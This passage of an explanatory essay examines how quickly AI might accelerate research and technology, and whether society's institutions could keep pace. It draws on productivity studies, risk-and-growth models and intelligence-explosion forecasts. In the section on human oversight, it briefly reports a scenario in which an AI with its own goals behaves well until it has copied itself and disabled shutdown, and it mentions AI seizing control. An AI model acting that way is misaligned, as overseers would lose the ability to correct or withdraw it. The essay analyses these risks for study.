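The comparison with electricity may be too pessimistic about adoption. Generative AI reaches people through phones and computers they already own, and the economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang count its fast spread among the features that distinguish it from earlier technologies. AI systems might also do much of the reorganising that factory owners once had to work out for themselves. But a company can give every employee a chatbot without rebuilding its work around AI, and the executives' survey suggests that few companies have done that rebuilding. Slow adoption would also give little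 protection against misuse. Jones warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI while bringing the risks forward, since an attacker needs to break only one link.

### More code, few more products

Software should show the effects of AI early, because developers adopted AI tools before most other workers and software can be made without building a factory. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share their work. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, because many of the apparent non-adopters in the same year were privately using AI. The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

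| Output per developer | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 per cent, but releases of finished software rose by only 30 per cent. This comparison slightly overstates the gap, because the figure for commits includes agents that work alone. According to Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, the researchers calculated no effect on releases for these agents because they cannot release software directly. Without them, commits rose by 140 per cent.

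Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the human work of reviewing changes, testing programs and deciding what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25. At that value, if the two inputs have equal weight, increasing one without limit while the other stays fixed raises the total by only about 26 per cent.

The extra software has not attracted extra use either. The researchers looked at four large marketplaces, including the app stores of Apple and Google. The number of new apps grew in most of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any. A growing share of the apps found hardly any users. It is unclear from the data whether many of them are poor or people need more time to discover them. Demirer and colleagues also cite a study of books, which found that AI tripled the number of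 new releases on Amazon between 2022 and 2025, while average quality fell.

This study is the best measurement so far of how much of a gain in one task is lost before the product is finished. It covers tools available up to early 2026, and better ones may write code that needs less review. Teams may also reorganise. Demirer told Eastwood that the bottlenecks reflect ways of working that predate AI. The study leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which includes most of what AI developers write to improve their models, so it provides little evidence about AI research itself.

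### Which fields would speed up first

Economist Benjamin Jones (2025), who co-wrote the 2017 paper with Aghion, says that how much AI accelerates a field of research depends on the share of tasks AI performs, its productivity at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks. The table combines these factors using the same substitution formula as before, with a σ of 0.5 for strong bottlenecks and 1 for weaker ones.

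| Share of research tasks AI performs | How much faster AI does them | Speed-up with strong bottlenecks | Speed-up with weaker bottlenecks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 100 times | 1.4 times | 4 times |
| 80% | 10 times | 3.6 times | 6.3 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 4.8 times | 40 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 times | 95 times |

If AI already does 80 per cent of the tasks in a field and bottlenecks are strong, making it ten times faster at those tasks hardly helps, but having it take over most of the remaining tasks helps enormously. More intelligence therefore helps much more in some fields than in others.

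Nearly all of the work in mathematics is reasoning, and a computer can check a formal proof, so AI can learn from its mistakes without waiting for a person to find them. Much of computer science is similar, although the need for computing power limits some of it. MacAskill and Moorhouse add theoretical economics, which needs little equipment but has no equally reliable way to check whether a theory is true.

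Fields that can replace some experiments with simulations would probably come next. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention synthetic biology, materials science and robotics. An early example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which has produced more than 200 million predictions. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that experimental methods would have needed millions of researcher-years to do something comparable. A predicted shape can suggest where a drug might attach to a protein, but chemists still have to make the drug and test whether it works.

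High-energy physics and drug development would gain least at first. A physicist with a new theory may need a new particle accelerator to test it. AI could produce promising drug compounds much faster than hospitals could test them, so the number of candidates would grow long before the number of approved medicines did. Faster approvals would require more trial capacity, or regulators willing to accept other kinds of evidence.

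## Why society might not keep up

Most inventions need no approval, so people may use them until a legislature, a court or a treaty sets limits. If the limits come late, everyone is exposed to the danger in the meantime. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* calls this the "pacing problem". Digital technology already causes it, and it would become far worse if technology advanced about ten times as fast as now. Drugs are an exception because they need approval first, so a slow regulator keeps good medicines from patients but also protects them from bad ones.

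### What stays slow

MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the inventions and political events of the century after 1925 happening in a single decade. The Second World War lasts about seven months, from its outbreak to its end with the atomic bomb. Thirty newly independent states write their constitutions within a year. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours instead of 13 days, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that if they had needed to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a quite different course, "filled with far more risks".

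If people also thought, argued and voted ten times faster, history would take the same course, only sooner. The danger comes from inventions speeding up while people do not. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its real historical pace, but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day, so they have a tenth of the time we had to understand the same developments.

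The table shows how many years of technological change, at the old pace, would happen during some human processes if technology advanced ten times as fast and the processes did not speed up.

| Process | Time it takes | Technological change in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice before an advisory meeting of the American drug regulator | at least 15 days | 5 months |
| An American presidential term | 4 years | 40 years |
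| A drug trial that follows patients for five years | 5 years | 50 years |
| From the first atomic bombings to the signing of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | 23 years | 230 years |

Some of these processes are hard to speed up even in an emergency. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration held its key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, and MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the rule on public notice was part of the reason.

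The last row shows what keeping up would require. The United States dropped the first atomic bombs in August 1945, and in July 1968 governments signed the treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. At ten times the pace, those 23 years become about 28 months. The Soviet Union would have tested its own bomb within five months of Hiroshima, and China, the fifth country to test one, would have done so within two years. A determined effort could have produced a treaty sooner, since governments did not spend the whole 23 years negotiating. But they spent part of that time learning what nuclear weapons meant for war and diplomacy, and it is hard to see how they could have learned this in 28 months.

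### Inventions nobody foresaw

Planning ahead could make up for some of the lost time, but nobody can list the inventions that will need managing. The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that the course of history depends heavily on what people come to know. Nobody can predict future knowledge by scientific methods, he reasoned, because anyone who could state a future discovery in full would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the course of history either. Popper still accepted some social forecasts, such as economists' predictions of what would happen under given conditions, which they could use to test their theories.

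His argument also allows for vaguer foresight. H. G. Wells described atomic bombs in a novel of 1914, but not in enough detail for his readers to draft a non-proliferation treaty. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that even someone trying hard in 1925 could not have come close to foreseeing many of the major challenges of the past century. They suspect that the technologies nobody has yet imagined may outnumber those on their own list, and they expect new ideas in science and philosophy to be even harder to predict.

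When technology changes at an ordinary pace, institutions can tolerate not knowing its effects in advance because they can learn by trial and error. Faster change gives them less time to learn from experience, so they must rely more on foresight, which is scarce.

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to see their colour first or put them back afterwards. So far people have drawn white balls, which are beneficial technologies, and grey ones, which do some harm as well as good. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons might have been a black ball if anyone could have made them from common materials.

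The urn analogy only partly supports the warning against speed for which it is often cited. Suppose that one ball in a hundred is black, meaning a technology that causes disaster. The chance of drawing at least one black ball in a hundred draws is 63 per cent, whether the draws take a century or a decade. Going faster brings the disaster forward without making it more likely. Speed raises the risk only if people would have used the extra time between draws to make the next ball less dangerous, for example by learning to control materials, detect outbreaks or police an agreement.

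### How unmanaged dangers pile up

As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose that a hazardous technology arrives every five years, and that society needs ten years to bring each one under control with laws, safeguards and trained inspectors. At any time, two such technologies are not yet under control. If technology speeds up tenfold and the response still takes ten years, a new hazard arrives every six months and twenty are uncontrolled at a time. Halving the response time reduces that number to ten. To get back to two, society also has to respond ten times as fast, bringing each hazard under control within a year.

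If the hazards are independent, the total risk from any given set of twenty technologies is the same, because each still goes unmanaged for ten years. But that risk is concentrated in a much shorter period. That is bad enough for people alive at the time, because they face in a decade what would otherwise have been spread over their own lives and those of their grandchildren.

Hazards can make the total worse by interacting, as when a cyberattack disables the hospitals treating victims of an engineered disease. The example also assumes that there are always enough people to work on all the hazards at once. If society has only enough experts and political attention for two at a time, it brings one technology under control every five years while ten more arrive. The backlog then grows for as long as the acceleration lasts, and each new hazard goes unaddressed for longer than the one before.

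### Where speed does the damage

Weapons can get ahead of defences because building a weapon is often a smaller job than protecting everyone from it. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that one insect-sized lethal drone for every person on Earth would fit inside a single large aircraft hangar. At present, a drone swarm costs much less than protection against it. Against engineered diseases, they suggest stockpiling protective equipment and installing germ-killing ultraviolet lamps indoors, but people would remain exposed until the equipment had been manufactured and the lamps fitted in millions of buildings. Rapid progress can also unsettle countries that have no wish to attack. An effective missile shield would let its owner launch a nuclear strike without fear of retaliation, so a rival that expected the shield within months might feel pressed to strike first.

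Faster growth also turns a small lead into a large one, which makes it easier to concentrate power. If the ability of AI systems doubles every year, a developer with a three-month lead has systems that are 19 per cent better than its rival's. If it doubles every month, they are eight times better. Turning a lead in AI into military power would still take time, because drones and robots have to be built in factories. But elections, courts and legislatures work on fixed timetables, and a government that gained a decisive advantage in the first year of a four-year term would not face voters for another three years.

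Human oversight fails earlier in the process. Developers now rely on people to notice bad behaviour in an AI system and train it away, and they can withdraw a faulty model. This works if they find the fault before the model has helped to build its successor. The position paper *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* therefore tries to estimate how much research output people would have to supervise. At Anthropic, people already see only about one in 2,000 of the records that its monitoring system flags. With ten times as many records and the same number of reviewers, they would see about one in 20,000. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a system with goals of its own might behave well until it had copied itself and disabled the means of shutting it down, when it would be too late to withdraw it.

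For workers, the pace of automation can matter more than its eventual extent. Suppose careers last 40 years and an occupation loses half its jobs over 20 years. Retirement alone can account for the decline if employers stop hiring. If the same decline takes two years, only about 5 per cent of the workers retire in that time, and employers dismiss another 45 per cent. Those people need new skills at the same time as many others do, and machines may take over their new occupation before they finish retraining. The economist Jean-Paul Carvalho argues that without competition policy and political institutions that adapt, the resulting inequality would far exceed any in history, and the expected boom might not happen at all. The slow adoption that Narayanan and Kapoor expect would ease this problem more than any of the other problems, since an AI system displaces workers only when an employer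 uses it.

Some early decisions are hard to reverse. The internet still runs on protocols that a few engineers chose decades ago, and the last significant treaty on outer space has stood almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect a period of rapid change to force many such decisions at once, such as who may claim resources in space and what legal rights AI systems should have. The question of AI rights is difficult because nobody knows which systems, if any, are conscious. Denying rights to beings that can suffer could cause harm on an enormous scale, but giving every copy of an AI system a vote would give political power to whichever system copied itself fastest. A wrong answer might also last longer than bad laws usually do, because a regime could run its army and civil service on AI systems that never change their loyalties.

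### Leaving problems to later AI

AI could also speed up adaptation, which the case so far assumes will stay slow. It could help draft laws, monitor treaties and find deals that suit both sides in a dispute. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest using AI negotiators that read each side's secrets, agree on terms and then forget everything except the deal. They do not claim that a fast century would be worse than a slow one. If AI that reliably does what people want will soon solve problems far better than we can, it may seem pointless to work now on anything except making it reliable.

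MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait for AI. Searching for drugs by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it much faster, because AI's results would far exceed the earlier ones. They also see limited value in preparing for technologies that will probably arrive late, such as nanotechnology or ways of reshaping people's preferences, although they think a few people should still study them.

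Other problems arise before AI is good enough to solve them. AI may be able to spread persuasive falsehoods before people can use it to manage the effects. People might also use moderately capable AI to seize control of a country or a company. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than that of AI seizing control by itself, because a takeover is easier with the help of willing humans who already hold some power. More capable AI developed later would then belong to the people who had seized control.

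Some solutions also work only if people start early. New institutions take years to negotiate, and officials need time to learn enough to judge the advice they get. Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of the world's future resources to a 20 per cent chance of having them all. They could promise in advance to share, but once one of them had won, it would have no reason to make that promise.

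Even excellent AI advice helps only if decision-makers can get it and are willing to use it. In early 2025, civil servants in sensitive jobs in Britain and America could not easily use the best publicly available models. Leaders may also ignore good advice they dislike, as they do now.

This is a convincing answer to the claim that everything except AI safety can wait. But it depends on the order in which AI gains abilities, which is hard to know. If AI became good at checking treaties and spotting fraud before it became good at designing weapons, society could leave far more to it.

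### Could faster growth be safer?

Some economists question whether slower progress would be safer. In a 2020 paper, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that we may live in a "time of perils", when our technology is advanced enough to destroy us but we are not yet rich enough to want to spend much on safety. Faster growth would raise the risk at first but get us through this period sooner.

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model in which the *hazard rate*, the yearly chance of an existential catastrophe such as extinction, depends only on the level of technology. If civilisation has to pass through a stage with a hazard rate of 1 per cent, and the stage takes 50 years, the chance of surviving it is about 61 per cent. At ten times the pace, the stage takes five years and the chance rises to 95 per cent. Stopping partway is the worst choice in this model,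 because a society that stays at a dangerous level forever will eventually suffer a catastrophe.

In one simulation, jumping ten years ahead raises survival only from 65 per cent to about 65.7 per cent.

This seems to contradict the backlog example, in which going faster did nothing to shorten anyone's exposure. The difference lies in where protection comes from. In the first model it comes with better technology, so it arrives sooner when technology advances faster. In the backlog example it comes from laws and training, which take ten years whatever the inventors do. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a case of the second kind themselves. The hazard rate is the level of technology multiplied by a safety factor, which falls over time on a fixed schedule:

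hazard rate = *A* × (1 + *t*)^−2, with *A* = (1 + *t*)^*k*

If *k* is 0.5, technology grows slowly and the chance of surviving forever is about 14 per cent. If *k* is 1.5, the hazards add up without limit and the chance is zero.

They mainly argue that spending on safety would rise with income rather than follow a fixed schedule. As people get richer, another purchase matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a sensible government would give up more consumption for protection. The hazard rate would then rise at first and later fall. Growth brings the safer period sooner, and the prospect of a better future is also a reason to be careful now.

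In these models, the effect of faster progress on total risk is less clear when the risk comes from the act of inventing, as in Bostrom's urn. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta). Making progress ten times as fast multiplies the yearly hazard by 10^ζ but cuts the time needed to reach a given level of technology to a tenth, so the total hazard changes by a factor of 10^(ζ − 1).

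| ζ | Total hazard at ten times the speed |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | about a third |
| 1 | unchanged |
| 1.5 | about three times as high |

Nobody has measured ζ. The worry that society cannot keep up is a worry that ζ is above 1, because people make more mistakes per invention when inventions come faster. A shortage of experts, as in the backlog example, would have this effect. Measures that protect against many inventions at once have the opposite effect. Testing sewage for new diseases, for instance, costs the same however many laboratories might have released one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that with good policy, faster progress can lower the total risk even at some values of ζ above 1.

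Their most important assumption is that governments weigh safety against consumption correctly, and they acknowledge that the results may weaken or reverse if governments do not. They write that slowing down reduces the total risk only if there is a policy failure "severe and lasting enough" to outweigh the benefits of growth. A tenfold acceleration could plausibly cause such a failure by leaving governments too little time to notice a danger and respond. Competition could also cause one. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that the balance developers strike between speed and safety depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) describes a third possibility, in which people give powerful AI systems fixed goals before anyone understands that more consumption means more risk. Rising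 wealth would then no longer lead to more spending on safety.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) state in the abstract of a newer version of their paper that total risk is lowest at some growth rate, and that this rate "may easily be high". Faster growth makes society both richer and safer up to that rate, but beyond it adds risk as well as wealth. The models therefore support avoiding stagnation more clearly than they support a tenfold acceleration.

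### The price of waiting

Slower progress would also mean more deaths and lower welfare. Charles Jones's *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) weighs these losses against the risk of extinction. An average American values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year and carries a 1 per cent chance of extinction for each year of use. The expected loss from another year of use is then 1 per cent of six years' consumption, or 6 per cent of one year's, while the gain is 10 per cent. Using AI is worth the risk until people are so rich that they value a year of life at ten times their yearly consumption. If the yearly risk is 2 per cent, the loss is 12 per cent from the start, and society should never use the technology. Jones says that he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

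How soon people reach that point depends on γ (gamma), which measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer, but if γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction.

In a second model, the danger comes all at once when society adopts the technology. The table shows the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. Jones also considers AI that cuts the yearly death rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

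| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 5% | 29% | 7% | 30% |
| 3 | 2% | 27% | 3% | 27% |

When γ, the measure of risk aversion, is 2 or 3, even infinite riches justify only a small risk of extinction, because there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make anyone. Longer lives justify a far larger risk. Extinction and ordinary deaths both shorten lives, so fewer ordinary deaths can make up for a higher chance of extinction. Caring more about future generations makes people less willing to gamble for consumption but, in Jones's model, much more willing to gamble for longer lives, since many future people would enjoy them.

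The table is about whether to adopt AI at all, but Jones's figures also allow a rough calculation about delaying it. In a world of eight billion people, halving a death rate of 1 per cent would prevent 40 million deaths a year, or half a per cent of everyone alive. Counting only those lives, waiting a year is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of extinction by more than half a percentage point.

The real threshold is probably lower. Most people who die in a given year are old, so on average they lose fewer years of life than the victims of an extinction would. New medicines would still need trials, so not all 40 million deaths would be due to the delay. And, as Jones notes, many people consider the end of humanity worse than the same number of separate deaths.

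A delay helps, however, only if people use it to make AI safer. Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that going slower is also dangerous, because people spend longer alongside AI systems that are already risky. In one scenario, based on the judgements of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, the monthly chance of losing control of the most advanced AI has to fall to about 1/57 of what it would be without protection. A developer that puts all its computing power into safety research can halve the danger about every three months, so it needs some 17 months. Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and if it is only half as productive as this assumes, the developer needs almost three years.

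## What forecasts of an acceleration depend on

A forecast that AI progress will accelerate combines several guesses, and people who agree on most of them can still disagree by many years. The main guesses are:

- the date when machines can do all, or nearly all, AI research
- the first speed-up, meaning how much faster software improves once they do
- the returns to research, *r*, which determine whether the pace then rises or falls
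- the growth of computing power, which politics can affect as well as engineering (Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026)
- the distance to the physical limits of what software can do on a given set of chips
- the spread to other fields, which matters only for forecasts about technology in general
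- whether companies or governments choose to slow down

Ord would add the generation time, the length of each round of improvement, which he thinks forecasters neglect.

### Putting the guesses together

The simulation in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) shows how several of these guesses combine. It starts on the day AI takes over all research at a leading company. Thirty AI systems replace each researcher, each as able as that person and thinking 30 times as fast. From then on, the company gets no more chips, and nobody pauses the work to check it.

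Davidson and Houlden say that software has doubled when it has improved as much as if the company had twice as many AI researchers. By this measure, they assume, software has recently doubled every three months. If the first speed-up is eightfold, the next doubling takes 11 days. After that,

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p* × (1/*r* − 1)).

Here *p* measures how much extra researchers help when they all work at once. At a *p* of 0.3, twice as many researchers raise the pace by 23 per cent. Each doubling takes less time than the last as long as *r* is above 1. But *r* falls a little with each doubling and reaches zero at the physical limit, so every run of the simulation eventually levels off.

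Davidson and Houlden assume that software and growing computing power each produced half of recent AI progress. If computing power stopped growing, matching a year of progress at the old pace would therefore take eight doublings of software, four of them to replace the missing growth in computing power.

Davidson and Houlden's inputs are partly guesswork. For the first speed-up, they drew on interviews with five AI researchers, whose estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from 2 to 20 times, with an average of 5. When the same researchers estimated each source of the gain separately, the average was 14. Davidson and Houlden converted the two averages to speed-ups of 10 and 28 for software alone, and cautiously settled on 8.

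A much larger survey by AI Impacts, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), gives some reason for caution. Its respondents thought that halving researcher effort over the previous decade would have reduced progress less than halving funding, training data or the fall in computing costs. However, so many answered "0%" or "100%" that some had probably misunderstood the question.

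The middle value of *r*, 1.2, comes from the image-recognition estimate after several adjustments. To estimate the distance to the limit, Davidson and Houlden compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs about 10^24 operations in 30 years of learning, and guess that training the first fully automated researchers will take about 10^28. Software could then improve ten-thousandfold before it learns as efficiently as people do. Better data and fewer biological constraints might allow a further gain of a factor of 10^4 to 10^10. The largest gain they could find in the historical record was a factor of 100 over three years.

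Davidson and Houlden then ran the simulation many times, drawing each input at random from its range. At least three years of progress happened within one year in 57 per cent of the runs, and within four months in 41 per cent. At least ten years of progress happened within one year in 18 per cent of the runs, and within four months in 12 per cent. They advise taking at most one digit of these figures seriously.

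### Changing one assumption at a time

With every input at its middle value, the formula gives 4.4 years of progress in the first year. The table shows the result when one input moves to either end of its range and the others stay at their middle values.

| Input | Range (middle value) | First-year progress at the low end | First-year progress at the high end |
|---|---|---|---|
| First speed-up of software | 2 to 32 (8) | 1.1 years | 6.7 years |
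| Returns to research, *r* | 0.4 to 3.6 (1.2) | 1.0 year | 11 years, the limit |
| Distance to the limit, in years of progress at the old pace | 6 to 16 (11) | 3.4 years | 5.2 years |
| Effect of parallel work, *p* | 0.15 to 0.6 (0.3) | 4.3 years | 4.5 years |

The returns to research make the most difference, followed by the initial speed-up. If either is at the low end of its range, full automation would do little more in its first year than make up for the lack of growth in chips. Davidson and Houlden are especially unsure about the distance to the limit, but it has less effect on the first year. It matters more for the chance of ten years' progress in one year, which is impossible if the limit is only six years' progress away.

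The headline probability also depends heavily on the range chosen for *r*. The method of sampling from that range gives *r* a 58 per cent chance of being above 1 before the simulation runs. Someone who expected *r* to lie between 0.4 and 1 would get a much lower probability from the same equations.

If computing power kept growing at its old pace, it would directly add about half a year of progress to the 4.4 years. If the company stopped work for six months of the first year, the 4.4 years would shrink to 2.4.

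A harder assumption to relax is that thinking can partly replace experiments, with an elasticity of substitution (σ) of exactly 1. If σ is 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, the ceiling on research effort limits the first speed-up to the bottom of its range or below. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, raises a related problem. If AI becomes cheaper to run but no more capable, the tasks machines still can't do eventually hold back progress. Davidson and Houlden avoid this problem by starting their forecast after full automation.

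They tried two variations themselves. The first allowed time to train new models, which hardly changed the results. In the second, AI took over research gradually instead of all at once. The chance of ten years' progress in one year rose to 32 per cent, but this version also used a higher *r* and a more distant limit.

### Forecasts and the questions behind them

In a 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked 299 AI researchers how likely this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI did nearly all research and development, its improvements would speed up technology, including AI itself, and within five years this could cause "technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, reports that 53 per cent put the likelihood at 50 per cent or more. That slightly overstates the result, because the middle answer,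 "about even chance", covered 41 to 60 per cent.

The survey also asked how likely explosive technological progress would be within two years of machines becoming able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. The median answer was 20 per cent, rising to 80 per cent for thirty years. The shorter period, two years rather than five, may explain part of the difference from the answers about the argument, but people may also be readier to accept an argument than to predict the event it describes. The medians were the same in 2016, 2022 and 2023, although language models improved greatly over that time.

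In August 2025 METR published a pilot study that compared experts with superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. METR asked them whether the growth rate of *effective compute*, which combines computing power with software efficiency, would triple by 2029. In May 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted that an AI system able to "autonomously build its own successor" would exist by the end of 2028. Cunningham and colleagues cite both forecasts.

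The most recent forecast is *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which the AI Futures Project published on 10 November. Its main milestone is the "superhuman AI researcher". A company has one when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. All the forecasters in the group now think a company will probably reach this milestone in 2027.

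| Forecaster | Event | Condition | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | explosive technological progress within two years | machines can outperform people at every task | 20% (median) |
| Experts, 2025 | growth of effective compute triples by 2029 | none | 20% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2025 | the same | none | 8% (median) |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | three years of AI progress in one | AI research fully automated, no new chips, no pauses | 57% |
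| Clark, May 2026 | AI that could build its successor by the end of 2028 | none | 60% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | no substantial deliberate slowdown | above 50% |
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 | the same | 35–65% |

Few of these numbers contradict one another. Clark's forecast is about whether an AI will be able to build its successor, while Davidson and Houlden's is about what follows once companies use a similar ability. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a chance of about one in three that such an AI will exist by the end of 2028 and then bring three years of progress in one year. This estimate is rough, because the two forecasts define the ability differently and a company might have such a system without letting it run unsupervised.

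According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel in 2025 expected AI to be comparable to a "technology of the century" by 2040. That could happen with or without an intelligence explosion.

### The measurement that changed forecasts

Much of the change in November came from a report by METR, which examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff from August to October 2026. METR concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the pace had risen 1.9-fold on Anthropic's own version of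 the Epoch index, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the increase. It guessed that AI caused about 80 per cent of the increase, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. That matches Lifland and colleagues' estimate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and is consistent with Anthropic's statement in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research.

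If software normally produces half of all progress, it must improve 2.4 times as fast for overall progress to be 1.7 times as fast. That is already above the lowest value in Davidson and Houlden's range for the first speed-up, which they expected only after full automation. If METR is right, the lowest values in that range look less likely. But AI may be using up easy improvements early, which would leave fewer for the fully automated researchers.

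The evidence has serious weaknesses. The index measures tasks whose answers are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow during the baseline period, 2023 to 2025. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended this as a way to avoid giving other developers "a roadmap", but accepted that it makes METR's work harder to check. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* adds that METR's researchers disagreed among themselves on some points, and that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public.

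METR saw no evidence of a major bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had changed its mind about this several times during the study and had little confidence in the conclusion. The doubled pace is not a self-sustaining acceleration, which would have to continue without more staff or chips.

### Why forecasters disagree

Definitions account for part of the disagreement. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) described an intelligence explosion to its interviewees as growth in AI capabilities "beyond our comprehension". A researcher who expected three years of AI progress in one year could reasonably doubt that such an explosion would happen, yet expect one under Chan and colleagues' definition. The definition of a superhuman AI researcher is also odd, because a company might prefer its AI to an excellent team without AI and still get much better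 results from using the AI and the team together.

Forecasters also use different methods. Many extend a trend, and a popular one is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that this measure is appealing because models quickly reach the top score on ordinary tests, whereas time puts easy and hard tests on a common scale. Even if the trend is good, forecasters still have to decide how long a horizon would be enough for an acceleration.

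*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) shows how much such choices matter. It forecasts when a company will have an "automated coder", meaning that the company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author, lowered the time horizon he required for this milestone from three years to one, at 80 per cent reliability, because a new model impressed him. If the time horizon doubles every four months, as he estimates, this change alone brings the date forward by about six months. He had also reduced his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four, which shortens the forecast by 15 months over ten doublings.

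By August the same forecasters preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers rather than time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says that an automated coder may not correspond to any finite time horizon. However, estimates of the speedup usually rely on programmers' own reports. METR found that staff using Anthropic's best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive on average, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

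A model of the feedback can include changes that a trend leaves out, but its forecasts depend on its assumptions. In November, Lifland and colleagues compared six forecasting methods. Extending the recent improvement in AI's research judgement gave July or September 2027, and extending the speed-ups that staff report gave mid-2028. Their full model gave February 2027, but only after they discarded every simulated history that did not match METR's finding. Before the report, even the most aggressive version of the model had put the chance of such a fast pace by November at less than 4 per cent. The remaining histories may be unrealistic because the model might be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues say they don't yet know where it failed. The six methods also rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is weaker support than it seems.

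Finally, forecasts depend on who is asked and how. The experts in METR's pilot gave the acceleration two and a half times the probability that the superforecasters did. Experts know the technology better, but people who expect AI to advance a long way may also be more likely to work on it. Experts also disagree widely with each other. In the 2025 panel, a quarter gave AI at least an 81 per cent chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous maths problems, by 2040, while another quarter gave it 30 per cent or less.

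The wording of a question can affect forecasts as much as the forecasters' expertise does. In the AI Impacts survey, some respondents named the year by which machines would have a 50 per cent chance of outperforming people at every task, and their median answer was 17 years away. Others gave probabilities for fixed years, and their answers implied that the same point was 34 years away.

### The record so far

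Forecasters have a poor record of predicting when advanced AI will arrive. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), the online version of a much older expert survey, notes that predictions tend to put it about 25 years away, no matter when they are made. More recently, the dates given by respondents to the AI Impacts survey became 13 to 48 years earlier in fourteen months, depending on how the question was worded.

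The best-known test of a fast forecast is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent during 2027. The scenario was always faster than the group's central forecast. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Kokotajlo considered 2027 the most likely year but gave a 50 per cent chance to 2028 or earlier, and his co-authors expected later dates. The article suggests treating the scenario as faster than about 80 per cent of possible outcomes.

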